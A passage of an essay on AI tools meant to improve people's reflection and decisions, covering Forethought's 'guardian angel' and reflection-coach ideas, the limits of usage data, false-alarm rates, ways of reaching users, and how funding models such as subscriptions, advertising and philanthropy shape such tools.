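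None of the companies' usage figures measure whether people decide better. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) conclude that ChatGPT provides economic value by supporting decisions, but their classification of conversations can show only that people want such support, not that it improves their decisions. OpenAI notes that users rate "asking" messages highly, but Claude's users also gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their judgment. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. It suggests interviewing people after they have received guidance, which would be a first step towards measuring the effect on their decisions.

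### Getting people to use them

Forethought points out that the people who would gain most from a reflection coach may be the least likely to want one. People have to be somewhat open to change before they will examine their own views, and those with fixed beliefs often aren't. This matters most for leaders of governments and AI companies, whose blind spots can affect everyone else. An executive who is sure his company has the best safety culture, for example, has no obvious reason to use an app that questions it.

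The main problem for a guardian angel, the tool that steps in before a mistake, is reliability. Suppose someone sends 100 messages a day and would regret one message a week. A tool that always catches that message, but wrongly flags 1% of the others, would give about seven false alarms for every useful warning, and most people would turn it off. To give only one false alarm per useful warning, it would have to wrongly flag only about one message in 700. Forethought therefore thinks it may be better to build the components now and finish the product once models are reliable enough for people to tolerate it.

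Developers could start with people who already want help badly enough to put up with an imperfect tool, such as people who are unhappy with how they use social media, or people facing a particular decision, like whether to move to another city for a job. They could also work with an existing mental health service on a tool that clients use between sessions. Similarly, a hospital could offer families a tool for care decisions when an elderly patient is about to go home. Families would then find the tool in the week they needed it, through an organisation they already deal with.

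Forethought also suggests building these functions into software people already use, such as email or an existing chatbot. For example, Gmail or Outlook could include a guard against sending heated emails. This would reach people who would never look for a reflection tool, but it would depend on the company that owns the software. Users could also get locked into trusting a mediocre tool if it became the default before anyone had tested it.

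Trust depends partly on whether a tool shows where its information comes from and how it protects private data, and also on who runs it. In *Forethought on AI for wisdom*, the reader who rejected "AI nag-ware" asked others to imagine Sam Altman running it. The same reader was willing to see an experimental trial, and admitted to having used other technologies after hating them at first. A guardian angel that people could try for two weeks and delete completely might win over some such sceptics.

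Forethought accepts that dedicated tools may be no better than ordinary chatbots. In that case, it thinks the best strategy would be to persuade chatbot companies to improve their own products. This is attractive even if dedicated tools are somewhat better, because so many people already use chatbots. A change that improved only 1% of ChatGPT's replies about relationships and personal reflection would improve about 480,000 replies a day.

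### Who pays, and for what?

How a tool makes money affects which of its results its makers pay attention to:

| Source of money | What it rewards | Problem for a reflection tool |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions from users | Renewals | People may renew because the tool is pleasant, and cancel once it has helped them |
| Subscriptions from employers | Fewer costly mistakes | The employer's interests may differ from the user's |
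| Advertising | Time and attention | A conversation that ends quickly earns less |
| Philanthropy | Results that the funder values and can check | Better reflection is hard to show, and grants end |
| Public funding | Wide access and results that officials can defend | Users may not trust the state with private thoughts |

Advertising is the business model least suited to these tools. Forethought describes how it leads social media companies to promote whatever keeps people on the platform. A reflection tool funded the same way would earn the most from users who kept using it without ever reaching a conclusion.

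Subscriptions are better because the user is the customer, but the company still has to persuade her to renew every month. The daughter may need help for six weeks and then not again for years. A single fee for help with one decision would suit her better and would remove the company's reason to keep her talking. But the company would earn less from each customer, so it would constantly have to find new customers.

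A philanthropist can fund a tool that people use briefly and don't much enjoy. But most grant programmes for reflection tools have paid for prototypes, which somebody still has to run after the grant ends. A public library or health service could run them and reach people who would never pay. Officials would have to defend the cost, though, and might judge a tool by how many people used it, since that is easier to measure than whether it improved decisions.

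Philanthropists could probably do more by paying for trials than by running a service. Companies have little reason to pay for a trial that might show their assistant helps people no more than a list of written questions. If an independent trial found a clear benefit, a hospital or an employer could request that specific tool, and a company could make money by supplying it.
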